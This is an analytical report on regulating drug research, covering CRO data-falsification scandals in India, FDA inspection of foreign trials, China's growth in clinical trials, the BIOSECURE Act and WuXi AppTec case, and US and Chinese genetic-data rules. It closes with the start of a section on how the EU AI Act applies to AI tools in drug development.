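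Clients' responses are better documented. AFP reported that a few of the medicines in the GVK decision had regained authorisation by July 2015 with data from elsewhere. Several Synapse clients had begun new studies before the committee's first opinion. It is less clear whether clients became more careful in choosing CROs. Sandoz, Teva, Mylan and Glenmark all had products on both the Semler and the Synapse lists, but some of the Synapse studies were older than the Semler case, so these companies may have chosen both CROs before either scandal.

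In September 2024, India changed its law to require CROs to register with the national regulator before conducting clinical trials or bioequivalence studies of new drugs there. The requirement took effect on 1 April 2025, according to Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Regulation of Clinical Research Organisations* (2024). Registration costs 500,000 rupees, roughly €5,000, and lasts five years. The CRO must document its quality controls, keep complete records and submit its contracts with outside providers of services such as data management. Officials can enter its premises without consent. If the CRO breaks the rules, officials can reject its results, suspend or cancel its registration, or bar it from further studies. Indian officials can therefore act directly against the CRO, which the EU's committee could not do.

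The new registration mainly affects CROs that run trials other than bioequivalence studies, rather than the laboratories in these scandals, because centres already registered for bioequivalence work did not have to apply again. It is unclear how much the European cases contributed to the change. *New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules, 2019*, a list kept by the Indian regulator CDSCO, includes a notification on CRO registration from 11 May 2023, almost seven weeks before Spain referred Synapse to EMA. That referral therefore can't have started the process, but the GVK, Semler and Synchron cases could have.

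In January 2026, India dropped the prior-approval requirement for some bioequivalence studies for export, which can now begin once the regulator has acknowledged a notice. Chambers' *Amendments to the Clinical Trial Rules* lists conditions including a standard crossover design, at least 18 healthy volunteers, and a drug already approved by India or certain other authorities, such as the US or EU. Studies of drugs for which a small change in dose can be dangerous still need prior approval.

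After a decade of scandals over export studies, inspections matter more than advance approval, because officials who approve a plan can't detect results that someone falsifies later. The new rules let the regulator review a study's records when the ethics committee that approved it renews its registration, which could be years later.

### Did the suspensions deter anyone?

Two more Indian CROs came under EMA review between Semler and Synchron. Pink Sheet's *Another Indian CRO Under EMA Lens Over Dirty Data Concerns* reported the review of Micro Therapeutic Research Labs, which had sites in Chennai and Coimbatore. The other was Panexcell in Mumbai. CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies* reported that inspectors there found exceptionally similar samples from different people, and that none of the companies selling the medicines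 had adequate data from other sources.

But the number of scandals depends on how often regulators catch misconduct as well as on how common it is. If 10 of 100 CROs falsify data and regulators catch 10% of them, the public sees one scandal. If only five falsify data but regulators catch 40% of them, the public sees two scandals, even though misconduct has halved.

The earlier decisions on GVK and Semler clearly failed to deter Synapse. Its suspicious results continued until 2018, three years after the GVK decision and two after Semler, and Spanish inspectors found that the CRO still lacked robust controls over its data in 2023. There is also good evidence that detection improved. Regulators now compare volunteers' curves across many studies, which can reveal copying that an inspector reading paper records would miss, and the FDA found Synapse's anomalies by analysing data it already held.

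The two explanations are compatible. In 2015, a manager at Synapse could have known about GVK and still expected to avoid being caught, because inspectors kept giving Synapse good reports. The consequences also came late, since the EU suspended medicines in 2024 over a pattern that began in 2013. Better detection should therefore deter more people, provided that regulators act on their findings sooner than they did with Synchron. Regulators could test this by publishing the share of inspected studies that show signs of falsification, grouped by the year the CRO did the work. If deterrence is improving, that share should fall among recent studies, even if scandals over older ones continue.

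## Clinical trials moving abroad and US inspections

The Indian laboratories lost work because European regulators stopped trusting their data. An older fear is that strict rules at home will lead companies to test their drugs where oversight is weaker and bring the results back. Applied Clinical Trials' *Foreign Clinical Trials Under Scrutiny* (2010) described public concern that drug companies were running trials abroad largely to cut costs and avoid strict oversight. The companies acknowledged that foreign trials were generally cheaper, but said they mainly wanted faster recruitment and more patients who had not yet received other treatment.

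The fear that sponsors will move trials abroad to escape stricter rules is justified only if three conditions hold. The rules at home must add enough cost or delay to affect where sponsors run trials. The other country must be laxer in practice, not just cheaper. The regulator at home must accept the results, either because its conditions for accepting foreign trials don't cover the difference or because it is unlikely to notice. A rise in foreign trials doesn't establish any of these conditions, since some sponsors go abroad because a country requires a local trial before it will approve a drug.

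### The US condition on foreign data

A sponsor that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first file an Investigational New Drug application (IND). The FDA has 30 days to review the plan for unreasonable risks, and can put the trial on hold. A trial that takes place entirely abroad does not need an IND, but its sponsor can still use the results to seek US approval (21 CFR 312.120).

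To count as support for approval, such a study must have followed Good Clinical Practice (GCP) and be open to FDA inspection. Under the federal regulations published online in the eCFR, GCP here includes approval by an independent ethics committee before the study starts, continuing review, and patients' freely given consent. The sponsor must describe, among other things, how it obtained consent, what it offered people to take part, and how it monitored the trial. The FDA can waive any of these requirements in the interest of public health. If a study doesn't meet these conditions, the agency won't count it as support for approval but will still examine the data, which may contain signs of harm.

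The FDA has allowed the use of data from foreign trials since 1975, according to *International Clinical Trials*, a presentation by Ayalew, an FDA official. In testimony to Congress, *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, Bollyky (2026) traced the growth of foreign trials partly to 2008, when the FDA amended the conditions for using these data. Before the amendment, a study had to follow either the 1989 Declaration of Helsinki, a set of ethical principles for doctors, or local law, whichever protected patients more (Federal Register, 2008). The amendment replaced this requirement with good clinical practice (GCP), which covers the integrity of the data as well as ethics (FDA, 2012).

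A sponsor that runs a trial abroad avoids the FDA's review beforehand, but its evidence must still meet the agency's conditions afterwards. This difference matters most to the patients because, as Bollyky points out, the FDA may learn of a first trial in China only when the sponsor submits the results, after any harm to participants has happened. These conditions can keep bad evidence out of an application, but they protect participants only if the sponsor and the hospital expect someone to check.

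### How often inspectors go

The FDA can inspect a hospital in Lima or Shanghai because the trial's sponsor submitted the data to the agency, as Ayalew explains. After receiving an application, FDA staff rank the trial's investigators by 23 risk factors such as enrolment, deaths and complaints. They usually choose three to five for inspection, according to *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. If inspectors find serious problems, the FDA can exclude the data from one patient, one site or the whole trial.

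The best-known figures on foreign clinical trials are old. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010) examined drugs and biologics, such as vaccines, that the FDA approved in the 2008 fiscal year. Of the 121 applications with enough information, 80% contained foreign data, and 10 applications contained only foreign data. Foreign sites made up 54% of all trial sites and had 78% of the participants, although one Swedish trial with almost 83,000 people inflated the participant share. For drugs alone, 57% of participants were abroad.

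The FDA had inspected 1.9% of the American sites and 0.7% of the foreign ones. It inspected no sites in 52 of the 72 countries involved. These included Peru, which had the fourth-largest enrolment, but also Denmark and Norway. Western Europe had 60% of the foreign sites, so most of the trials abroad in 2008 were not in countries known for lax regulation.

The foreign share of inspections has changed little since then. In the 2009 fiscal year, 119 of the FDA drug centre's 458 inspections of investigators (26%) took place outside the United States, according to *Good clinical practice regulatory inspections*, an article for Indian trial sites. McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney (2025), in *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, counted 2,836 routine inspections for drug applications from 2017 to 2023, and 29% were abroad. (Bollyky's testimony cites this paper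 for a claim that 93% of inspections were in the United States, but the paper's figure is 71%.)

About two-thirds of the investigators in a subset of recent applications worked abroad, according to GAO. If the same proportion held for all the applications in the FDA study, investigators in the United States were about five times as likely to be inspected as those abroad. In 2008 the ratio was just under three. This comparison is rough because the subset leaves out many applications and the FDA keeps no full list of trial sites. FDA officials told GAO that they find American data more informative because American patients receive the other treatments common in the United States. They also said that domestic inspections make better use of inspectors' time.

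EMA carries out a larger share of its inspections abroad than the FDA does. *Comparison of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Processes for Marketing Applications* covers 55 applications that both agencies received and inspected between 2009 and 2015. The FDA carried out 53% of its investigator inspections outside the United States, while EMA carried out 75% of its own outside the EU. The two agencies share some findings, so the FDA can learn more about foreign sites than it would from its own inspections alone.

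Inspections fell sharply during the pandemic and have partly recovered. Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends* reports about 650 inspections across all FDA-regulated research in the 2021 fiscal year and over 1,000 in 2024. For human drug trials alone, FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports more than 590 inspections and remote assessments in 2025, and 14 warning letters.

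### Whether foreign sites do worse

The published results do not suggest that trials abroad break the rules more often. McGuire and colleagues, who work at the FDA, compared the agency's final classifications of routine inspections.

| Final result | United States (2,009 inspections) | Abroad (827 inspections) |
|---|---|---|
| No action needed | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| Problems for the site to correct voluntarily | 19.9% | 15.0% |
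| Official action recommended | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The foreign sites did slightly better overall. The difference in the last row is based on five American inspections and four foreign ones, too few to mean much. Ayalew likewise found no evidence of worse compliance abroad, and the FDA had said the same in 2010.

The study is decent evidence against a large difference, but its gaps could hide the cases people worry about. The FDA normally announces routine inspections in advance, which gives a site time to tidy its records. The study left out inspections prompted by complaints, inspections that a site refused, and all bioequivalence studies, which were the type at issue when European regulators suspended generics tested in India. It also grouped all foreign countries together, so good results in Germany could mask poor ones elsewhere.

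From the 2012 fiscal year to March 2023, the FDA carried out 730 clinical research inspections in India but only 46 in China, according to GAO. Much of the Indian total probably comes from bioequivalence work, and most trials in China never support a US application, so the low number doesn't by itself prove that the FDA neglected China. Inspection results in China improved over time. From 2009 to 2015, 12 of the FDA's 25 inspections there found nothing that needed action, compared with 17 of 20 from 2016 to July 2023. That is encouraging, but 20 inspections are too few to show much about a country that now starts thousands of trials a year.

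Clean inspections are also somewhat hard to interpret in any country. The share of inspections in which FDA inspectors listed possible violations fell from 23.5% in 2017 to 10.4% in 2023. McGuire and colleagues suggest that electronic systems and better training may have improved compliance. Beth Weinman, a former FDA lawyer quoted in *7-year FDA review finds improved GCP compliance* (Hayes, 2025), said that fewer inspections and less experienced inspectors might be a better explanation. Some inspectors also complained to GAO that the FDA classified the problems they found too leniently.

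### Why China overtook the United States

China is the most important case for understanding why trials move. Barwick, Xia and Xia (2026) found in *From Free Rider to Innovator* that China had less than 8% of the world's clinical trials in 2010 but was registering more each year than the United States by 2020. They attribute the increase mainly to a change in health insurance.

Before 2016, China's national insurance covered mostly generic drugs, and patients paid for new ones themselves. The government then began negotiating the prices of new drugs with companies every year and adding those drugs to its reimbursement list. Prices fell by half on average, but far more patients could afford the drugs, and revenue from the cancer drugs on the list rose by 500%, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China Is Now a Global Drug Innovation Powerhouse*, a summary of the paper. Companies therefore had much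 more to gain from developing a drug for Chinese patients.

To separate the effect of insurance from other causes, Barwick and colleagues compared China with the United States, and diseases within China with each other. Suppose insurance began to cover many lung cancer drugs but hardly any for a skin disease, and that lung cancer trials then rose by 60 and skin trials by 20. The 20 that both gained could have come from anything that helped Chinese research in general, but the extra 40 for lung cancer would be evidence that insurance had an effect. In the real data, trials grew more in the disease areas that gained more coverage, and the areas that never gained any showed no systematic rise.

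They then divided up the increase in cancer trials, which was 1,004 from 2016 to 2024. The first trial count below is from the summary, and the others are calculated from the percentages.

| Cause | Share of the growth | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement reform | 43% | 439 |
| More scientific knowledge and returning talent | 24% | About 240 |
| Joining ICH, faster trial approvals and industrial subsidies | Under 1% | Fewer than 10 |
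| Unexplained | About a third | About 315 |

The near-zero share for regulation is striking because Bollyky's explanation relies heavily on regulation. Bollyky argues that sponsors who found the US process slow turned to China because it had joined ICH, cut the wait for permission to start a trial from years to weeks, and offered subsidies and large specialised hospitals.

The decomposition may understate the effect of faster approvals. They helped every disease area at once, so comparing areas is a poor way to detect their effect, although Barwick and colleagues also used the regulator's application records. The count starts in 2016, so it leaves out any immediate gain from the 2015 reform that cleared the backlog of trial applications. The causes may also depend on each other, since a bigger market is worth less to a company that must wait years to begin a trial. If so, no single percentage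 for either cause is quite right. The figures also cover only cancer, the largest area of research.

Even so, the paper is strong evidence against the idea that China's rise consists mostly of Western trials moving to avoid Western rules. According to Stanford SCCEI, Chinese firms account for 88% of the increase after 2015, and most of these trials were not moved from another country. They may still matter to the FDA, because Chinese firms have doubled the number of drugs they license to multinationals, which receive the trial data along with the drug. An American company can therefore rely on a trial in Shanghai that it never decided to run.

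### Early trials

The fear is more plausible for a drug's first trials in people, which small companies run to find out whether it is safe and worth pursuing. Bollyky estimates that early trials in China cost a third to a half as much as American ones and run three to five times faster. These estimates reflect wages, recruitment and hospital capacity as well as regulation, so they can't show how much of a sponsor's savings comes from differences in the rules.

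They do suggest that the threat of rejected data deters sponsors less at this stage than one might expect. Suppose the Boston sponsor could run its first trial at home for $9 million or in China for $4.5 million. If the FDA refused the Chinese data, the sponsor would have to repeat the trial at home for another $9 million. China is still cheaper on average unless the chance of refusal is above 50%, the point at which the expected cost reaches $9 million (4.5 + 0.5 × 9). The sponsor also learns sooner whether the drug works. A refusal does far more damage after a final trial, because it delays sales of a drug that is nearly ready.

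Sponsors may also move trials abroad for reasons other than strict US rules. *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) cites Charlie Paterson of PA Consulting, who argues that the FDA's loss of experienced staff in 2025 has led to more cautious advice and more trials on hold, pushing companies towards other regulators. If he is right, the FDA could bring some trials back by hiring staff, without relaxing any rule.

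### India after 2013

India is a more direct test because it tightened its own rules. In early 2013 the government required sponsors to compensate injured participants, on terms so broad that they could cover a drug's failure to work, and required ethics committees to register with the national regulator. Later that year it began to require video recordings of patients giving consent. The regulator approved about 500 trials in 2010 and around 100 in 2013.

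Some sponsors probably left India because they could not predict how much compensation the strict rule would require them to pay. But approvals had already roughly halved by 2012. In 2013, India's Supreme Court was also holding up approvals in a case about abuses in earlier trials, so part of the drop came from trials that sponsors wanted to run but could not. India later narrowed the compensation rule.

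To show that trials relocated, a researcher would need to find sponsors that opened sites elsewhere for trials they had planned in India. Even that would not show that the sponsors moved to laxer countries. A sponsor might choose Poland because it could insure against injuries there at a known price, even if Polish inspectors were at least as strict as India's.

### The FDA's statement of September 2026

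On 2 September 2026, the heads of the FDA's centres for drugs, biologics, devices and cancer published a joint statement on foreign trials. Three patients had died in separate gene therapy trials in China, and two members of Congress had asked the FDA to reject data from Chinese sites it had not recently audited, according to BioSpace.

The statement does not go that far, and it leaves 21 CFR 312.120 unchanged. Sponsors can still run a trial abroad without an IND, and the FDA can still refuse the data if the trial did not follow GCP or inspectors can't get in. The changes concern enforcement. The FDA promises more foreign inspections, including of first trials in people, which it has seldom inspected. It will update its criteria for choosing sites to reflect risks in particular countries, train its reviewers to spot unreliable data, and ask sponsors earlier where their data come from. It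 also plans to publish more about what inspectors find and about sites that deny or put conditions on access.

Publishing cases where inspectors were denied access could change sponsors' behaviour more than the other measures, because sponsors could then avoid a hospital before spending money there. A sponsor could require the hospital by contract to admit inspectors, as GCP already advises, but a contract can't help if the hospital's government refuses to let inspectors in.

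The statement also has an economic side. One of its concerns is that Americans lose the chance to join trials of new treatments, which is a separate issue from whether foreign data are reliable. A senior FDA representative told BioSpace that the agency wants a level playing field, so that companies can't cut corners by moving trials abroad, and the agency is working to bring early trials back to the United States. The FDA has also proposed halving the application fee for drugs with at least one Phase 1 trial, the first stage of testing in people, based in the United States after 1 October 2027, according to Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data*.

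The discount would probably move few trials by itself. A company pays the fee only when it applies for approval, years after choosing where to test the drug, and most drugs never get that far. If the discount were worth $2 million and one drug in ten reached an application, it would be worth $200,000 on average when the company chose its first site, far less than the $4.5 million saved by going to China in the Boston example.

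The FDA's leaders anticipated the objection and wrote, "This is not protectionism", adding that they welcome foreign data and that many foreign institutions produce work of the highest quality. Their defense is fair for the inspections, since inspectors have visited foreign sites far less often than those sites' share of the data would suggest. The FDA has also accepted evidence solely from China when it could check that evidence. In April 2025 it approved penpulimab, a cancer drug, with support from a trial run only in China, after its inspectors had visited three of the investigators, as Goodwin notes.

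The answer is weaker for the fee discount, which rewards a trial for its location regardless of how well the sponsor runs it. The country-based criteria are ordinary risk management if the FDA bases them on inspection findings. But its published results do not show that foreign sites in general do worse, so it would need to publish results by country to show that it had singled out the right countries.

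Many sponsors were already reviewing their Chinese partners because of the BIOSECURE Act, a US law aimed at certain biotechnology suppliers. According to Goodwin, many now also ask whether China will respond with its own restrictions, possibly including limits on FDA inspections. If China limited those inspections, even a well-run trial in Shanghai could become unusable in the United States.

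## US and Chinese restrictions on research contractors and data

A firm cannot satisfy two governments by meeting the stricter requirement if each wants the same work kept on its own territory, or if one penalises the firm for obeying the other. The United States and China now both restrict who may handle patients' samples and where genetic data may go.

### The BIOSECURE Act

The BIOSECURE Act became US law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. It limits federal spending on "biotechnology companies of concern". A failed 2024 bill named five such companies: the contractors WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics, and the gene-sequencing firms BGI, MGI and Complete Genomics. The enacted version names none (Ropes & Gray, *BIOSECURE Act Enacted*, 2026). The White House's Office of Management and Budget must publish a list by 18 December 2026.

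OMB can list a company involved in biotechnology if the Defense Department has already named it a "Chinese military company" under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. It can also list a company the Defense Department has not named if it finds that a foreign adversary's government controls the company and that the company is a security risk, for example because it does joint research with that country's military. Only companies listed in this second way get a notice and 90 days to object.

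Once the prohibitions apply, a federal agency can't buy equipment or services from a listed company or hire a contractor that uses them to carry out the contract. Researchers can't spend federal grants on them either. But the Boston sponsor could still use a listed laboratory for a privately funded trial, even while it worked on a federal contract for another product. Medicaid rebate agreements and Medicare Part D discount agreements don't count as federal contracts for this purpose, so selling drugs to patients in those programmes does not by itself bring a company under the Act.

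The dates below are the latest the law allows, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update*.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2026 | OMB publishes its first list |
| June 2027 | OMB issues guidance |
| June 2028 | Officials revise the federal procurement rules |
| August–September 2028 | The prohibitions take effect |
| About June 2033 | Protection for older contracts ends |

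Law firms disagree about which contracts get that protection. Ropes & Gray concludes that contracts signed before the prohibitions take effect get five more years, whichever listed company they are with. Latham & Watkins, in *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law Limiting Grants With Biotechnology Companies of Concern*, and Greenberg Traurig conclude that there is no grace period for contracts with companies that were on the military list when the Act was signed, which included BGI and MGI. A university that depends on federal grants and has an MGI sequencer should probably plan for the stricter reading, because it has to keep buying reagents for the machine.

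### From federal contractors to their suppliers

A federal contractor has to find out what its suppliers use. Greenberg Traurig recommends contracts in which the supplier declares that it is not a listed company and the customer can end the contract if it becomes one. McCarter & English's *Supply Chain Hide And Seek* (2026) warns that this contract flow-down can reach firms that don't think of themselves as biotechnology companies, including software makers and hospital groups. The U.S. Senate's *BIOSECURE Act of 2025* (2025), a stand-alone version of the bill, counts storing and transmitting data about biological materials as a biotechnology service.

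Section 805, a separate defence procurement rule, applies sooner. Since 30 June 2026 the Defense Department has been unable to sign contracts with companies on the military list. From 30 June 2027 it also can't buy goods or services that include a listed company's products anywhere in the supply chain.

A CRO that runs 100 studies, five of them with federal money, could legally keep a listed laboratory for the other 95. But it would have to track which samples belong to which study and document the separation, and it could lose the federal work after a mix-up. If another laboratory is nearly as good, dropping the listed one everywhere is cheaper. The Act allows market splitting but gives many firms a reason to avoid it.

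### The listing of WuXi AppTec

WuXi AppTec does chemistry, testing and manufacturing for more than 4,000 customers and sells no drugs of its own. About 70% of its 2025 revenue came from customers in the United States, 15% from China and 11% from Europe, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026).

The Defense Department put WuXi on the military list on 8 June 2026. Goodwin's *BIOSECURE Update* (2026) summarises the department's grounds as indirect ownership by the body that oversees China's state enterprises, and indirect affiliation with the country's defence science agency and its army. WuXi sued three days later. On 7 August the court's chief judge, James Boasberg, ordered the department not to enforce the listing while the case continued.

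Boasberg found that officials had misread their sources. They had claimed that a state-linked investment fund owned 5.32% of WuXi, when WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund's assets. WuXi calculated that the fund had held about 0.001% of the company.

The evidence for the other two grounds was a Chinese government document from October 2022. It lists approvals for the use of human genetic material in drug trials and names the applicant, hospital, CRO and outside laboratory for each. The applicants were mostly global drug companies. WuXi and its subsidiaries appeared only as outside laboratories, but the department described them as partners of the universities and the military hospital where the trials took place. Boasberg observed that the department's logic would also make the University of Michigan a Chinese military company, because it was the applicant for a study at a hospital belonging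 to one of the same universities.

The court did not decide whether WuXi belongs on the list. The department removed WuXi in November, but "without prejudice to relisting", according to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. OMB was not a party to the case and could still name WuXi under its own criteria.

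### What customers did, and what the accounts show

Akin's *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2025) predicted that listed companies would quickly lose commercial partners. Within weeks of the June listing, one American drug company paused all dealings with WuXi and others halted clinical-stage work. Two ended or redirected programmes, citing their need for government funding. Another adopted a company-wide policy against using WuXi, and a supplier suspended shipments. The court also noted disruption among foreign firms with business in the United States.

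This happened about two years before any BIOSECURE prohibition has to apply, and to a company that OMB had not listed. In Boasberg's view, the customers were not panicking. Greenberg Traurig estimates that moving the production of a biological drug to another manufacturer takes 12 to 24 months. A customer that expects to leave eventually therefore has good reason to start before others seek the same replacement. Once it has paid to qualify a new supplier, it is unlikely to pay again to return to WuXi, so even a listing that a court blocks after two months can change the supply chain for years.

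WuXi's revenue still rose 38.6% year on year in the first nine months of 2026, to 45.54 billion yuan, and sales in its chemistry business rose 51.5%, according to headlines carried with EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026). The company raised its full-year forecast again.

Both can be true. The documented losses came to "millions of dollars" a year, and a loss of $67 million would be only 1% of the $6.7 billion annual revenue. The listing was in force for two of the nine months. Drug programmes last for years, so revenue in 2026 mostly reflects contracts signed earlier, and the loss of a project to a competitor in July may not show up in the accounts until 2028. Some chemistry customers may also expect the Act not to apply to them, since the Senate's definition centres on biological materials.

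WuXi supplied the evidence on both sides. It had to show serious harm in its lawsuit but would rather show growth to its shareholders. The court evidence about customers' decisions came from declarations by its chief executive, who did not have to list the customers that stayed. Quarterly figures for new orders from American customers would be a much better measure than total revenue or a selection of cancellations.

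WuXi began to adjust before the Act passed, agreeing in December 2024 to sell its American and British cell and gene therapy business to Altaris, an American investment firm. But it has also spent about $600 million on a factory in Delaware. A 2024 survey by BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, suggests why some customers have stayed. Of 124 companies, 79% had at least one contract with a Chinese-based or Chinese-owned manufacturer, and they estimated that switching could take up to eight years. BIO's members would bear the cost of a fast transition, so eight years may be an overestimate.

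### The US rule on health and genetic data

Unlike the BIOSECURE Act, which concerns suppliers, the Justice Department's data security rule, 28 CFR Part 202, concerns data. Since April 2025, it has applied to transactions that give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or firms and people tied to them, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. The rule binds American firms whether or not they receive federal money.

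The rule is strictest for genetic data. American firms can't give a Chinese company access to the genomes of more than 100 Americans, or to samples from which it could derive them. The threshold is 1,000 people for other "'omic" data, such as measurements of all the proteins in a blood sample, and 10,000 for ordinary health records, according to the University of California's *Compliance Alert*. American firms also can't sell health records above that threshold to a Chinese buyer. They can hire a Chinese vendor to process them if they meet security, audit and record-keeping requirements, according to *FAQ DOJ Bulk Transfers Final Rule EO 14117* (2025) from ACRO, the trade association for CROs. The rule still applies when names are replaced with codes, whereas the GDPR sometimes doesn't.

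Two exemptions matter for drug research. One lets companies send foreign regulators the coded patient data those regulators need to authorise a product. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Joins the Data Security Program Conversation* describes the other, which covers transactions "ordinarily incident to and part of" a trial that the FDA regulates or that supports an application to the agency. On paper, a sponsor can therefore send American patients' samples to a laboratory in Shanghai if its trial requires it.

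The FDA has made the trial exemption risky to use. In June 2025 it stopped new trials that sent Americans' living cells to China for genetic engineering, and said it was reviewing all trials that had relied on the exemption. Epstein Becker Green's *DOJ’s Final Rule on Bulk Data Transfers* reports that new trials would need "domestic handling of sensitive biological materials", and interprets this as discouraging sponsors from using an exemption they are legally entitled to use. In September 2025 the National Institutes of Health added limits on sharing samples that also go beyond the Justice Department's rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *NIH Adopts Bulk Sensitive Data Policy Beyond DOJ Rule Requirements* (2025). By July 2026 a House committee was investigating how major drug companies handled health data in their Chinese trials, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ’s Bulk Sensitive Personal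 Data Rule* (2026).

### The Chinese rules

China has its own controls on genetic material, in regulations that took effect in 2019 and detailed rules from 2023. A foreign company can't collect or store Chinese patients' samples itself and must work with a Chinese partner, usually a hospital. Sending samples abroad requires government approval. Before the partners give genome data to a foreign organisation, they must report the transfer to the authorities and submit a backup copy. A security review is also required if the data include sequences from more than 500 people.

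Other health records come under China's Personal Information Protection Law. Since 2024, a company that sends abroad sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 people in a year has generally needed either a certification or a standard contract, similar to the EU's clauses, filed with the regulator. For 10,000 people or more, it needs a government security assessment. The Data Security Law also forbids anyone to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without permission. Chinese officials could decide that this ban applies to FDA inspectors who want to read a hospital's charts.

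China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 prohibits anyone from helping to carry out a foreign government's discriminatory measures against Chinese companies, and a company that suffers losses can sue. Supply-chain security rules from 2026 may also penalise firms for following foreign restrictions. State Council Order 837, in force since 1 July 2026, applies export controls and security review to Chinese investment abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig expects it to limit the transfer of know-how to foreign partners.

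Officials have a lot of discretion under these laws. Changing suppliers for a better price is clearly allowed, but it is uncertain how officials would treat a firm that drops a Chinese laboratory because an American customer told it to.

### A trial that needs two laboratories

Suppose the Boston sponsor tests a cancer drug on 300 patients in the United States and 600 in China, and needs to sequence every tumour. It would prefer one laboratory, because two laboratories can classify the same tumour differently.

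| Arrangement | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory in Shanghai | Prohibited unless the trial exemption applies, and the FDA wants domestic handling | Samples stay, but results for 600 people need a security review before they go to Boston |
| One laboratory in Boston | Allowed | Samples from 600 people need export approval |
| A laboratory in each country | Allowed if Shanghai receives no American samples or genomes | Samples stay, but the results still need a security review |

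If China refuses to let the samples leave and the FDA insists on domestic handling, no single laboratory can do all the work. The sponsor has to pay for two laboratories and send both the same reference material to check that their results agree. It also needs China's permission to combine the results in Boston. Without that permission, each laboratory could run the same analysis and share only summary figures, but the FDA's reviewers could not then examine individual Chinese patients' data.

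If OMB lists the Shanghai laboratory and a federal grant pays for part of the trial, the sponsor can't spend the grant on that laboratory after any grace period ends. A cancellation letter that cites the BIOSECURE Act could become evidence against the sponsor in a Chinese court. A careful lawyer would probably advise the sponsor to let the contract expire without giving a reason, which would also make it harder for researchers to count how many contracts have moved because of the Act.

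### Security and cost

The case for the data rule is that foreign governments can obtain Americans' data through ordinary business deals. The Department of Justice argues in a fact sheet that they can combine health, genetic, financial and location data to study people's habits and their visits to sensitive places. Genetic data deserve special caution because people can't change their genomes after a leak, and the data also reveal information about their relatives. A limit can be sensible even if no government has misused such data yet.

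There is little public evidence of misuse, however. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA blocks new clinical trials that ship cells from US to China*, the FDA cited "mounting evidence" of problems when it stopped the cell-therapy trials but gave no examples. The Defense Department did not rely on secret evidence against WuXi, though such evidence may exist in other cases. Garguilo (2026), chief editor of the trade publication Outsourced Pharma, welcomed the injunction but accepted that the United States still has to decide how to protect its drug supply.

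The BIOSECURE Act is harder to defend as data protection. It covers factories that grow biological drugs in tanks of cells, even though that work requires no patient records. It also exempts genetic data that are lawfully compiled and publicly or commercially available. The data rule already addresses access to Americans' genomes more directly, and it also applies to private research.

The better argument for the Act is that the United States should not depend on a rival for its medicines. But acting on that argument would require finding out which drugs have no other supplier, and a company's ties to the Chinese army are a poor guide to that. Moving the work can also make patients wait longer for drugs, because a new factory needs validation and a change of site can delay the FDA's review of a pending application.

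Some supporters also want to move the work back to the United States for economic reasons. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed restricting American investment in Chinese biotechnology. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the proposal and complained that American laboratories with higher ethical standards "go empty" (Select Committee on the CCP, *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains*, 2026). The proposal would not restrict drug companies' licensing deals, according to *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (Liu, 2026). An American company could therefore still buy the rights to a drug discovered and tested in Shanghai, though it might be unable to invest in the firm that developed it.

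## AI tools used in drug development

The US and Chinese restrictions depend mainly on who handles the samples and data, while rules on AI tools depend more on how they are used. A drug developer can use the same general-purpose model to suggest new molecules, pick patients for a trial or draft a report to the FDA, and each use brings different duties.

Two sets of rules affect AI tools used in drug development. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products and applies most of its requirements to those it classes as high-risk. Medicines regulators focus on the evidence and decide whether to trust a result that an AI model helped produce.

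| Use of AI | EU AI Act | Medicines regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Finding drug candidates | Probably exempt as research | Outside the FDA's draft framework |
| Selecting patients | Exemption disputed; high-risk in some designs | Good Clinical Practice (GCP); FDA draft framework |
| Reading scans | High-risk for most medical devices; exemption disputed for tools that serve only a trial | GCP; FDA draft framework |
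| Cleaning trial data | Seldom high-risk | GCP; FDA draft framework if errors could affect the results |
| Drafting submissions | Seldom high-risk | Outside the FDA draft unless it affects safety or the reliability of results |
| Controlling manufacture | Seldom high-risk | FDA draft framework; draft Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing guide |

Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) likewise concludes that most AI used over a medicine's life cycle will not be subject to the Act's high-risk requirements.

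### Reach beyond the EU

The AI Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The Act binds providers that supply systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and deployers located in the EU. Article 2(1) also covers providers and deployers elsewhere "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*).

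That last clause fits research supply chains well. Suppose the contract research organisation (CRO) in Hyderabad runs an AI tool on its own servers and sends a list of suitable patients to a hospital in Kraków. Nobody has sold software in Europe, but the hospital uses the output there. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, limits the clause to output that the firm intends for use in the EU. The clause therefore probably doesn't cover a vendor whose customer unexpectedly forwards a result to Europe.

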